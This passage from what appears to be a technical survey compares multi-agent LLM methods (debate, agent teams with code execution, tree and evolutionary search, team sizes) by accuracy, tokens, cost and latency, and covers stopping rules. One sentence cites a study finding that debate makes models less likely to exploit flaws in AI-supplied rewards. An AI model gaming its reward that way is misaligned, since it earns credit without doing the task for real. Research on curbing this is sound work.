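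Debating agents need a similar skill because they have to tell which of several conflicting answers is right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems alone and to judge differing answers. The model first writes several solutions to each problem and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The training keeps only problems with both right and wrong solutions, because the model can't practise choosing between answers when they all agree. It then uses those conflicting solutions in a debate.

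*MADA-RL* (2026) trains separate generators, which answer in the first round, and critics, which read those answers and write new ones in every later round. Only the last round's answers count. Because a critic could earn credit just for repeating a correct answer, the method trains critics with a counterfactual advantage. This kind of signal compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which can separate a critic's contribution from the quality of the answers it received.

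*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that using debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model supplies the rewards, makes models less likely to exploit flaws in those rewards.

In Choi and colleagues' model, agents only count answers, but training could teach them to do more. As with Zhu and colleagues' trained debaters, it would be hard to tell whether discussion caused any improvement, especially if the training also improved solo answers, as *Learning from Self-Debate* aims to do. A fair test would compare debate with voting, using the same trained agents and the same number of tokens.

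## What is gained by combining several agents with execution?

Many systems for writing code copy the division of labour in a software company, with separate agents for planning, coding and testing. In AgentCoder, one agent writes tests, a second runs the program on them, and a third revises the program using the results. In MapCoder, four agents work in sequence. The first finds relevant examples, the second makes a plan, the third writes the program and the fourth debugs it. These systems use both several agents and execution, so a gain over a single answer could come from either.

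Ashrafi, Bouktif and Mediani (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation*, used 19 models to test a team of agents and an execution-based debugger, both separately and together. In the team, an analyst writes a plan, a coder follows it, and a tester reviews the program and can ask for up to three revisions. The debugger runs a failing program on a visible test and records the variables in each block of code. One agent uses this record to find the faulty block, and another rewrites the program. For the earlier `mean_positive` program, the record would show that `pos` was empty just before the division.

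The table gives average running time and average accuracy over HumanEval and HumanEval+, which has the same problems but 80 times as many tests.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.1% | 7.7 |
| Analyst and coder | 53.3% | 20.9 |
| Analyst, coder and tester | 54.0% | 48.5 |
| Debugger | 61.0% | 31.1 |
| Analyst, coder and debugger | 61.7% | 38.4 |
| Analyst, coder, tester and debugger | 61.2% | 68.4 |

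Without the debugger, the teams did no better than a single answer and took up to six times as long. Adding the debugger raised the three-agent team's accuracy by 7.2 points, but that was only 0.2 points higher than using the debugger without the team.

On HumanEval alone, the full team led the debugger by an average of 0.96 points. This wasn't significant even at the 15% level that Ashrafi and colleagues chose, which is more lenient than the usual 5%. The whole lead comes from one old model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which rose from 29.3% to 47.5%. Gains and losses among the other 18 models nearly cancel. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved only 3% of the problems with a single answer, so the agents may have helped it mainly by fixing answers that the test program couldn't run.

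Scores for a few other models also changed a lot. GPT-4o mini scored 80.5% with the debugger and 92.1% with the full team, a gain of 19 problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 53.0% alone to 29.9% when it followed an analyst's plan.

The comparison slightly favours the debugger alone, which had up to ten rounds, but only four when it worked with the other agents. Ashrafi and colleagues also didn't test resampling. The debugger took four times as long as a single answer, and generating four independent programs in that time and filtering them by the visible tests might have done about as well.

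### Searching wider or deeper

Instead of giving agents fixed jobs, a system can decide after each result what to try next. REx does this by choosing which program to repair. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, arranged the attempts in a tree. Programs written from the task alone branch off the root, and each revision branches off the program it revises. Every program has a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of visible tests it passes. The method, adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS), works as follows:

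1. Start at the root of the tree.
2. Choose between going wider, which means writing a new program at this point, and going deeper, which means continuing from a program already below it. To choose, draw a random score for each option from a distribution based on its past results, and take the option with the higher draw.
3. After a choice to go deeper, pick one of the programs below in the same way and repeat step 2 there. If that program has no revisions yet, revise it.
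4. Score the new program and update the distributions along the path that led to it.
5. Return to step 1 until the model calls run out, then submit the program with the best score.

In one version of the method, the distribution for an option with past scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ is

$$\text{Beta}\Big(0.5+\sum_i r_i,\; 0.5+\sum_i (1-r_i)\Big).$$

Suppose the model has written two programs from scratch, which scored 0.2 and 0.3, and then two revisions, which scored 0.7 and 0.8. At the root, going wider has the distribution Beta(1, 2), with an average of 1/3, and going deeper has Beta(2, 1), with an average of 2/3. Random draws from these distributions favour going deeper five times out of six, so the search uses most of its calls on the promising programs but still sometimes starts afresh. If the revisions had scored badly, it would have written new programs more often.

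Misaki and colleagues compared AB-MCTS with repeated sampling and with a standard tree search that always generates five answers at a time. On CodeContests with GPT-4o, AB-MCTS beat both for most budgets up to 128 calls. With DeepSeek-V3, which they tested with up to 512 calls, the methods did about equally well up to 64 calls, and AB-MCTS did better after that. They also tried two versions of AB-MCTS on three machine-learning competitions with up to 128 calls. Both beat repeated sampling in two of the competitions. In the third, one version won and the other finished slightly behind.

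These comparisons match the number of calls but not the number of tokens. Revising a program takes more input tokens than writing a new one, so AB-MCTS's lead would probably be smaller if both methods used the same total tokens. AB-MCTS also needs a reliable score to guide the search, which rules out many tasks without tests.

A later version also chooses which model to ask. According to VentureBeat, it begins with a balanced mix of models and gives more of the work to those that do well on the problem. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports that o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 together beat each model alone by a large margin on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But the results use pass@k, so a user would still need a way to recognise the correct answers.

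### Evolving a population of programs

Some problems have no pass mark. One example is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A computer can check and score any proposed packing, even if nobody knows the best one. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for problems like this. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its loop, which imitates natural selection:

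1. Keep a population of programs, each with a score.
2. Show a language model some of the better programs and ask it to change them.
3. Run each new program and score its result with an evaluator, which the user usually supplies.
4. Add the new programs to the population and return to step 2.

The programs can write out a solution directly or search for one. When they search, the language model is improving a search method. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one such search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best known method in this setting had been Strassen's from 1969, which uses 49. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the search program went through 15 mutations, which changed several of its parts. Evolution should have its greatest advantage over independent sampling in cases like this, because an independently sampled program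 would have to include all of those changes at once.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether this advantage appears on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so they used a similar open system, ShinkaEvolve. They compared it with independent sampling and with a sequential method in which the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran, and writes another batch. Unlike evolution, this method doesn't favour high-scoring programs. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models.

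The table shows the results on four of the problems. A higher number is better in every row. The AlphaEvolve results are for reference only, because it probably had a much larger budget and more help from experts.

| Problem | Independent sampling | Sequential method | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles in a square | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Placing points so that no three form a small triangle | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
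| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

Over all nine problems, independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four, and the sequential method did so on six. Both finished in one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can write many programs at once. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts may be partly luck. At this budget, though, choosing the best programs as parents brought no clear benefit. AlphaEvolve's much better result on the spheres shows there was room to improve, but it's impossible to tell whether its search method, its budget or its expert help made the difference.

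How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, all three methods lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Hints in the prompt also had a large effect. ShinkaEvolve matched the best known circle packing from earlier work with that system in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes expert advice, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. A system with better hints could therefore appear to have a better search algorithm.

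Gideoni and colleagues also used evolution and sampling to design workflows of several model calls for competition maths problems. Each search tested its candidate workflows only three times, so it tended to pick ones that had scored well by luck. On new problems, the winning workflows did worse than a plain majority vote.

Other evolutionary systems may use the same budget better. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems at matched budgets. But simple sampling can also match or beat ShinkaEvolve on about half of such problems, so this result doesn't show that CodeEvolve is better than sampling.

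### Teams on long tasks with tools

Writing a short program takes a few calls, but an agent that researches a company or fixes a bug in a large project may use tools dozens of times. A team can divide such a task, though its members then have to pass information to each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams on six benchmarks of this kind (four before a 2026 revision). It covers 260 configurations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

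There were four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results. A decentralised team debates until it reaches a consensus. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but the other agents can also talk to one another. The table gives average success rates for single agents and two of the team types.

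| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Kim and colleagues express these changes as percentages of the single agent's score, so the largest gain, from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, is +80.8%. The largest loss, from 56.8% to 17.0% on planning, is −70.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

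The financial tasks divide naturally among several agents. One agent can research news and regulation while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent had to follow these leads one after another, and often did not follow them far enough. The planning tasks do not divide naturally. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

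On software bugs, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than a single agent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

### A threshold at 45%

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that predicts when a team will help. They fitted a regression to all 260 configurations, in which the benefit of adding agents depends on how well a single agent does:

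$$0.040 - 0.236z.$$

Here $z$ is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at $z = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%, according to Kim and colleagues. Above that rate, the single agent makes too few mistakes for the gains from a team to outweigh the effort of coordinating it.

The general pattern is better supported than the exact threshold. The 0.040 in the formula has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A decentralised team scored 66% on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 63%, and a coordinator worsened results on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored only 34%. The rule predicted the direction of the change in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations on the bug-fixing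 and command-line tasks, but each combination had only 20 tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a system rather than a universal principle.

The full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains a little over a third of the variation in success rates among configurations it hasn't seen. Most of that comes from obvious factors, since a much simpler regression using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The full regression was more useful for ranking, and picked the best of the five set-ups for 87% of the held-out configurations. However, these came from the same six benchmarks, and predicting success rates on a new kind of task proved difficult.

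In a widely quoted result, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures need care because they are estimates of extra work, based on the agents' logs. When they counted failed tasks instead, Kim and colleagues found that teams had about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent.

It is also unclear how well the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues state that teams and single agents used the same number of reasoning tokens, but also report that a centralised team solved only a third as many tasks per thousand tokens as a single agent, at almost the same success rate. These can't both be true unless the two figures count different tokens. If the teams did use more, their losses look worse and their gain on financial tasks less impressive. Neither this study nor Tran and Kiela's comparison at equal thinking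 tokens includes a majority vote over several independent runs.

### Searching for software flaws together

Looking for security flaws in software is also easy to divide among agents, because each can read a different part of the code. In August 2026, Anthropic compared two ways to do this with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents with identical prompts could search anywhere in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

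| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents seem to have been three times as efficient as the independent agents. But the independent agents were told to search the core directories, and about half of the coordinating agents' finds were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Much of the difference may therefore come from the freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, rather than from the forum or the reviews. Letting independent agents choose where to search, with the same 27 million tokens, could separate these effects.

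Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the coordinating agents missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. The coordinating agents also built their own tools, began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Anthropic expects such specialisation to outperform uncoordinated search in future. The choice of model also made a large difference, since a coordinating team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

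In this search, one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also tested teams of 10 to 80 agents on a project where mistakes could spread, building an online fantasy game in 12 hours. In the teams of 80, agents running on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

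Anthropic also tried assigning the agents to specialised teams or making one agent chief executive. Neither made much difference, and all the games were bad. This fits Ashrafi and colleagues' finding that job titles alone add little. How well the agents worked together depended heavily on the model, as in the hidden-profile discussions.

Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate code branches the same name. A larger team of identical agents may therefore explore fewer ideas than its size suggests.

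### How many agents should a team have?

Kim and colleagues tested teams of one to nine agents with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size, and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested a wider range of team sizes, from 1 to 32 agents, on web development. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book, known for the observation that adding people to a late software project can delay it further. The teams built eight applications, such as an online shop and a library system, with the same model and the same four job types throughout. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose.

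Wu and colleagues call eight agents the optimal team size, but tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency. Suppose one agent would use 20,000 tokens to build an application and a team of eight would use 80,000. Each member of the team uses half as many tokens, but the application takes four times as many. In the experiment, total tokens rose with every increase in team size. A larger team would have to produce better software or finish sooner to justify the extra tokens. The experiment compared team sizes only on tokens, so developers can't use the figure of eight to decide how many agents they need.

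Wu and colleagues then designed a team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator, and tested it on five applications. It completed 84% of the required functions, while MetaGPT, an older role-based system, completed 51%. But the new team used four times as many tokens and almost six times as much time, so the comparison can't show that its structure was better. The budgets were much closer in a separate comparison with Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, where both systems averaged 7.6 calls and used about 7,400 tokens. The team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code 82.0%, with most of the difference coming from two of the five applications. The team also took longer, averaging 215 seconds to Claude Code's 160, mainly because of one slow run.

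## What do these methods cost, and when should a system stop?

Counting model calls underestimates the compute that a debate or repair loop uses, because later calls must also process the output of earlier ones. This added input grows faster than the number of agents or turns.

### How much a debate reads

Suppose $n$ agents debate for $r$ rounds, the question has $q$ tokens, every answer has $a$ tokens, and each agent keeps the full history. In round $t$, an agent reads the question and all $n(t-1)$ answers from earlier rounds, including its own. Over the whole debate, the agents write $nra$ tokens and read

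$$nrq + n^2a\,\frac{r(r-1)}{2}.$$

In a debate with three agents, three rounds, 500-token answers and a 200-token question, the agents write 4,500 tokens and read 15,300. Nine independent samples also write 4,500 tokens but read only 1,800. The debate therefore uses 3.1 times as many tokens in total, close to the 3.4 times that Ferreira and colleagues measured.

Doubling the team to six agents doubles the number of tokens written, but it raises the number read to 57,600 because twice as many agents each read twice as many answers. Dropping the third round, which often adds little accuracy, cuts the three-agent debate's total from 19,800 tokens to 8,700. Keeping all three rounds but showing agents only the latest answers cuts the total only to 15,300.

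### How much a repair loop reads

Repair has the same problem when every earlier attempt stays in the context. If each program has $a$ tokens and the feedback on it has $f$, the model reads

$$kq + (a+f)\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens over $k$ turns, so the reading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The table uses a 200-token task, 500-token programs and 300 tokens of feedback.

| Turns | Tokens written | Read, full history | Read, latest failure only | Read, new programs from scratch |
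|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | 9,000 | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 38,000 | 9,200 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 156,000 | 19,200 | 4,000 |

Showing the model only its latest failure, as Arimbur did, makes the total text it processes grow in proportion to the number of turns, but the model may repeat an earlier mistake.

### From tokens to money

Providers charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists September prices for GPT-5.5 of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) lists $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. For both models, an output token costs six times as much as an input token.

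At GPT-5.5's prices, the three-agent debate costs about 21 cents and the nine samples cost about 14 cents. The debate uses 3.1 times as many tokens but costs only 1.5 times as much. A system could buy 13 independent samples for the price of the debate, while a comparison at equal total tokens would allow 28. Matching total tokens therefore favors voting much more than matching cost does.

The gap shrinks further with reasoning models. If each answer also takes 5,000 thinking tokens, which the provider bills as output and the other agents don't read, the debate costs about 5% more than the nine samples.

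Prompt caching also lowers input costs. The provider stores its processing of a prompt and charges less for that text when a later prompt begins with it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual input price, input costs fall by 72% in the ten-turn repair loop with full history, because each prompt is mostly a copy of the one before. They fall by only 34% in the debate, because most of each agent's input is new in each round. The opening text must match exactly, so a system that shuffles the answers or rewrites the history loses much of the discount.

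### Why the wait differs from the bill

Every model call adds to the bill, but latency depends on how many calls must run in sequence. If each call takes 10 seconds, nine parallel samples finish in little more than 10 seconds, while a three-round debate takes at least 30.

The turns in a repair loop run one after another, and in each one the model writes code and then the tests run. Running the tests can take longer than generating the code. If the tests take two minutes per turn, five turns take almost 11 minutes, ten of them spent on testing. Five separate programs, written and tested in parallel, would take just over two minutes. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, banning execution cut Claude Code's running time by about half.

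Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, measured the cost and response time of a system that answers questions about health checks. A user might ask how their blood pressure has changed, whether the trend is worrying and what to do about it. The multi-agent version sends the parts of the question to specialist agents that run in parallel, then merges their answers. The single-agent version picks one specialist. The table gives averages over 120 questions.

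| | Single agent | Several agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 2.98 | 5.08 | 1.70 |
| Input tokens | 17,580 | 27,470 | 1.56 |
| Output tokens | 809 | 1,535 | 1.90 |
| Seconds to full answer | 14.7 | 19.2 | 1.31 |
| Cost per question | $0.0095 | $0.0193 | 2.02 |

The wait grew much less than the number of calls because the agents ran in parallel. The cost grew more than the number of either kind of token, so the extra calls must have gone to more expensive models on average.

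The multi-agent version cost twice as much as the single-agent version. The main AI judge gave it 1.797 out of 2, up from 1.695, and two human raters preferred its answers about two thirds of the time. Serious errors were about as common in both versions. However, the questions needed 2.3 specialists on average and the single-agent version used only one, so it was bound to leave parts unanswered. A single prompt covering every part might have done as well for less money.

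### Where long runs spend their tokens

When an agent acts over many steps, almost all the tokens it uses can be input. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both images and text. In seven recorded attempts to control a simulated body, input made up 98.2% to 99.5% of the tokens. Even if each input token cost a sixth as much as an output token, input would account for at least 90% of the bill without caching.

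Runs that used more tokens did not always take longer. In two successful attempts to reach a chair, Gemini 4 Argon used 158,000 tokens and took 437 seconds, while DeepSeek used 938,000 tokens and took 406 seconds.

Astra, which completed the most planning tasks, used 55.5% of its tokens on tasks it failed. Eight tasks that required the simulated body to sit down accounted for 64% of those tokens, and none of the ten models completed any of them. Models could use many tokens on these tasks without succeeding because the limits were 101 rounds and two million tokens, compared with eight rounds and 320,000 tokens for several other groups of tasks.

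Debates can also grow very long. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li and colleagues compared the token use and accuracy of several workflows on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using one 7-billion-parameter model with its thinking mode off. A few debates reached about 70,000 tokens. Debate with opposing sides and a judge used the most tokens on average and scored 82.5%, below the 86.9% of a single answer. The Du debate protocol scored 90.3%. Self-reflection scored 91.8% and used far fewer tokens than either kind of debate.

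Self-reflection may have led because this model was unusually good at revising. When Li and colleagues tested models only as revisers on programming problems, this model scored 92.1% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.3%. Thinking mode was another alternative to debate, raising the model's single-answer score on ARC-Challenge to 90.0%. The comparison doesn't include a vote.

Li and colleagues also found that failures were concentrated among the questions that used the most tokens, so a long discussion was more often a sign of a hard question than of progress towards an answer. Cutting long debates short could still do harm, because some of them ended with the right answer.

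### Stopping a vote once it is settled

The safest way to reduce compute is to stop sampling when more votes can't change the result. With nine answers and two options, the result is settled as soon as one option has five votes. With more options, it is settled when the leading option's margin over the runner-up is larger than the number of answers still to come.

A system can save more samples by accepting a small risk, for example by also stopping if the first three answers agree. The table compares both rules when answers are independent and there are two options, with the accuracy and average number of samples in each cell.

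| Chance that one answer is right | Always draw nine | Stop when settled | Also stop if the first three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73.3%, 9 samples | 73.3%, 7.4 samples | 72.7%, 6.4 samples |
| 0.8 | 98.0%, 9 samples | 98.0%, 6.2 samples | 97.6%, 4.9 samples |

With a model that is right 80% of the time, the first rule uses 31% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy, while the second uses 46% fewer and lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. Both rules save more samples on easy questions, where the answers agree sooner.

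These savings make the system slower, because it has to look at each answer before deciding whether to ask for another. At 10 seconds per call, 6.2 samples in sequence take about a minute, while nine in parallel take about 10 seconds. A compromise is to draw five answers at once and ask for the other four unless all five agree. At 80% accuracy, this uses 7.7 samples on average and never takes more than two steps.

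### Debating only doubtful questions

A system can also answer each question once and hold a debate only if the answer looks doubtful. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, trained a small classifier to make this decision:

1. One agent answers the question, argues against its own answer, and states its confidence in both positions.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the question and the response, such as the length of the question, the stated confidence, and the number of words like "maybe" and "however".
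3. The classifier turns these features into a score between 0 and 1. A low score suggests a wrong answer that a debate could fix.
4. If the score is below 0.7, two agents argue for and against the answer and a judge decides. Otherwise the system returns the first answer.

Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on two datasets and tested it on six others. The table shows results for four of those six, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the agent. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and VQA-v2 contains questions about photographs. Debate could fix some of the agent's errors, and the last column gives the share of those errors that iMAD sent to a debate.

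| Test | Single answer | Debate on every question | iMAD | Questions debated | Fixable errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6%, 653 tokens | 81.9%, 4,034 tokens | 82.0%, 1,300 tokens | 13.5% | 60% |
| MMLU | 86.8%, 764 tokens | 89.5%, 3,348 tokens | 89.2%, 1,010 tokens | 7.5% | 49% |
| GSM8K | 71.3%, 618 tokens | 76.4%, 3,446 tokens | 84.8%, 1,025 tokens | 21.9% | 85% |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5%, 2,245 tokens | 81.0%, 8,796 tokens | 81.3%, 3,489 tokens | 7.2% | 47% |

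The classifier missed up to half of the fixable errors, but accuracy hardly suffered because it also skipped debates that would have done harm. On GSM8K, debating every question corrected 19.1% of the answers and turned 14.0% from right to wrong, while iMAD corrected 16.2% and turned 2.7% from right to wrong. Across these four tests, 45% to 74% of the debates iMAD held corrected an error.

Stated confidence was a worse guide to when to debate. A rival method, DOWN, which debates only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, used slightly fewer tokens but scored only 72.6% on GSM8K. Rules based on disagreement among votes can also miss many errors. Hu and colleagues' rule skipped 31 of the 47 errors that debate corrected.

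The savings reported for iMAD are probably too large. On GSM8K, Fan and colleagues report an average time of 1.6 seconds for both iMAD and a single answer. But iMAD debated 22% of the questions, and a debate took 8.0 seconds on average, which should add about 1.8 seconds per question. The same calculation for tokens gives an average of about 1,370 instead of the reported 1,025. That would still be 60% fewer tokens than debating every question.

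A vote over five answers scored only 74.5% on GSM8K, but this may not be a fair test of voting, because the default temperature in these experiments was 0.

### Ending a debate with a sequential test

Once a debate has started, the system has to decide after each round whether to pay for another. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted a statistical test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, a judge model gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents agree. The test then compares two explanations of the scores so far:

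$$L_R=\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}.$$

Here $f_1$ describes the typical scores of debates in which the agents have converged, and $f_0$ those of debates in which they haven't. The ratio $L_R$ measures how much better convergence explains the scores after $R$ rounds. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, the system stops and accepts the answer when $L_R$ reaches $0.95/0.05 = 19$. If $L_R$ falls to 1/19, it stops and reports that the agents haven't converged. Otherwise it runs another round, up to a maximum of eight.

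In one of Morandi's simulations, $f_1$ is a Beta(6, 3) distribution (mean 0.67) and $f_0$ is Beta(3.5, 6) (mean 0.37). If the judge gives a score of 0.70 after the first round, that score is about 8.5 times as likely under convergence. This ratio is below the threshold of 19, so the debate continues. If the second score is also 0.70, the two ratios multiply to about 73 and the debate stops. A first score of 0.85 would give a ratio of 111 and end the debate after one round. A first score of 0.20 would give a ratio of 0.02 and end it without agreement.

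The calculation assumes that each round's score is independent of the last, but the scores come from the same continuing discussion. In simulations with strongly correlated scores, error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%.

Morandi then tested the rule on real debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 200 questions per test. This time, $f_1$ came from debates that ended with the right answer and $f_0$ from debates that ended with a wrong one.

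| Test and method | Accuracy | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, vote over three answers | 99.0% | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K, five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15.0 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K, sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| MMLU, vote over three answers | 94.4% | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| MMLU, five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 15.0 | 52.5 |
| MMLU, sequential test | 94.2% | 32.0 | 116.1 |

On GSM8K, the stopping rule cut the number of calls by a factor of 3.7 and lowered accuracy by two points, which is within the noise. On MMLU, debates ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of the questions, and the cost more than doubled. The judge's average score was 0.93 when the agents agreed on a right answer and 0.95 when they agreed on a wrong one, so the scores were almost no help in deciding which debates to stop.

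Morandi argues that fitting $f_0$ and $f_1$ in advance is useful because it lets developers see, before they use the rule, that the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. But he fitted them to only 40 questions per test. At the accuracies in the table, 40 questions would include two or three wrong answers on MMLU and probably one at most on GSM8K, so $f_0$ was fitted to very few debates. A vote over three answers, the simplest method, also did as well as any other, matching the full debate on both tests with a fifth of the calls.

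### Repairing only while it pays

A repair loop needs a spending limit as well as a test of success. Nolasque and colleagues built such a limit into a system that answers questions about company accounts. The system plans its searches, drafts an answer, and runs a program that checks the arithmetic, units and sources. If the check fails, the system may draft another answer or try to repair the existing one.

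Before each call, the software counts the tokens in the prompt and reserves enough for the longest allowed reply. It blocks the call if the total would exceed the remaining budget. The budget is measured in output tokens, and each input token counts as 0.17 output tokens to reflect their relative prices. Suppose 600 tokens remain in the budget and a repair needs a 2,400-token prompt and a reply of up to 256 tokens. The repair could use up to $0.17 \times 2{,}400 + 256 = 664$ tokens of the budget, so the system stops.

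The table compares this system with a single answer from the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 1,000 questions.

| Budget in output-equivalent tokens | Single answer | Planning, checking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At 1,000 tokens, planning used up the budget before the system could draft an answer. From 1,500 tokens upwards, the system stayed 3 to 5 points ahead of the single-answer system. Little of this lead seems to come from repair, because the system was already 3.4 points ahead at 1,500 tokens and could not attempt repairs below 3,000. The single-answer system could use a larger budget only to read more documents. Nolasque and colleagues didn't test voting, which could have used the extra tokens to generate more answers.

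A budget limits the loss, but it doesn't show whether the next attempt is worth its price. A simple rule is to continue while

$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the next attempt turns a failure into a success, $V$ is the value of a success, and $c$ is the cost of the attempt. In the earlier example of equal numbers of easy and hard problems, successive new programs solved 30%, 21%, 14% and 10% of the problems that remained. If an attempt costs $2 and a success is worth $15, the system should stop after the third, because the fourth would bring in only $1.50 on average.

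Liu and colleagues report the cost and benefit of a second attempt. GPT-5.5 first tried 89 computer terminal tasks, at an average cost of $1.81, and passed 68.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash then summarised each attempt without knowing whether it had succeeded, and GPT-5.5 started again with the summary. The summary and second attempt together cost $1.15, and the pass rate rose to 75.7%. General advice written without seeing the first attempt raised the pass rate only to 69.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from the record of the first attempt.

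The first attempts cost about $2.60 per solved task, but the second round cost about $16 per additional solved task. Much of the second round's cost came from repeating tasks that GPT-5.5 had already solved. With a reliable test, the system could repeat only the 31.5% of tasks that failed. Each additional success would then cost about $5 or less, if those tasks cost no more than average to repeat.
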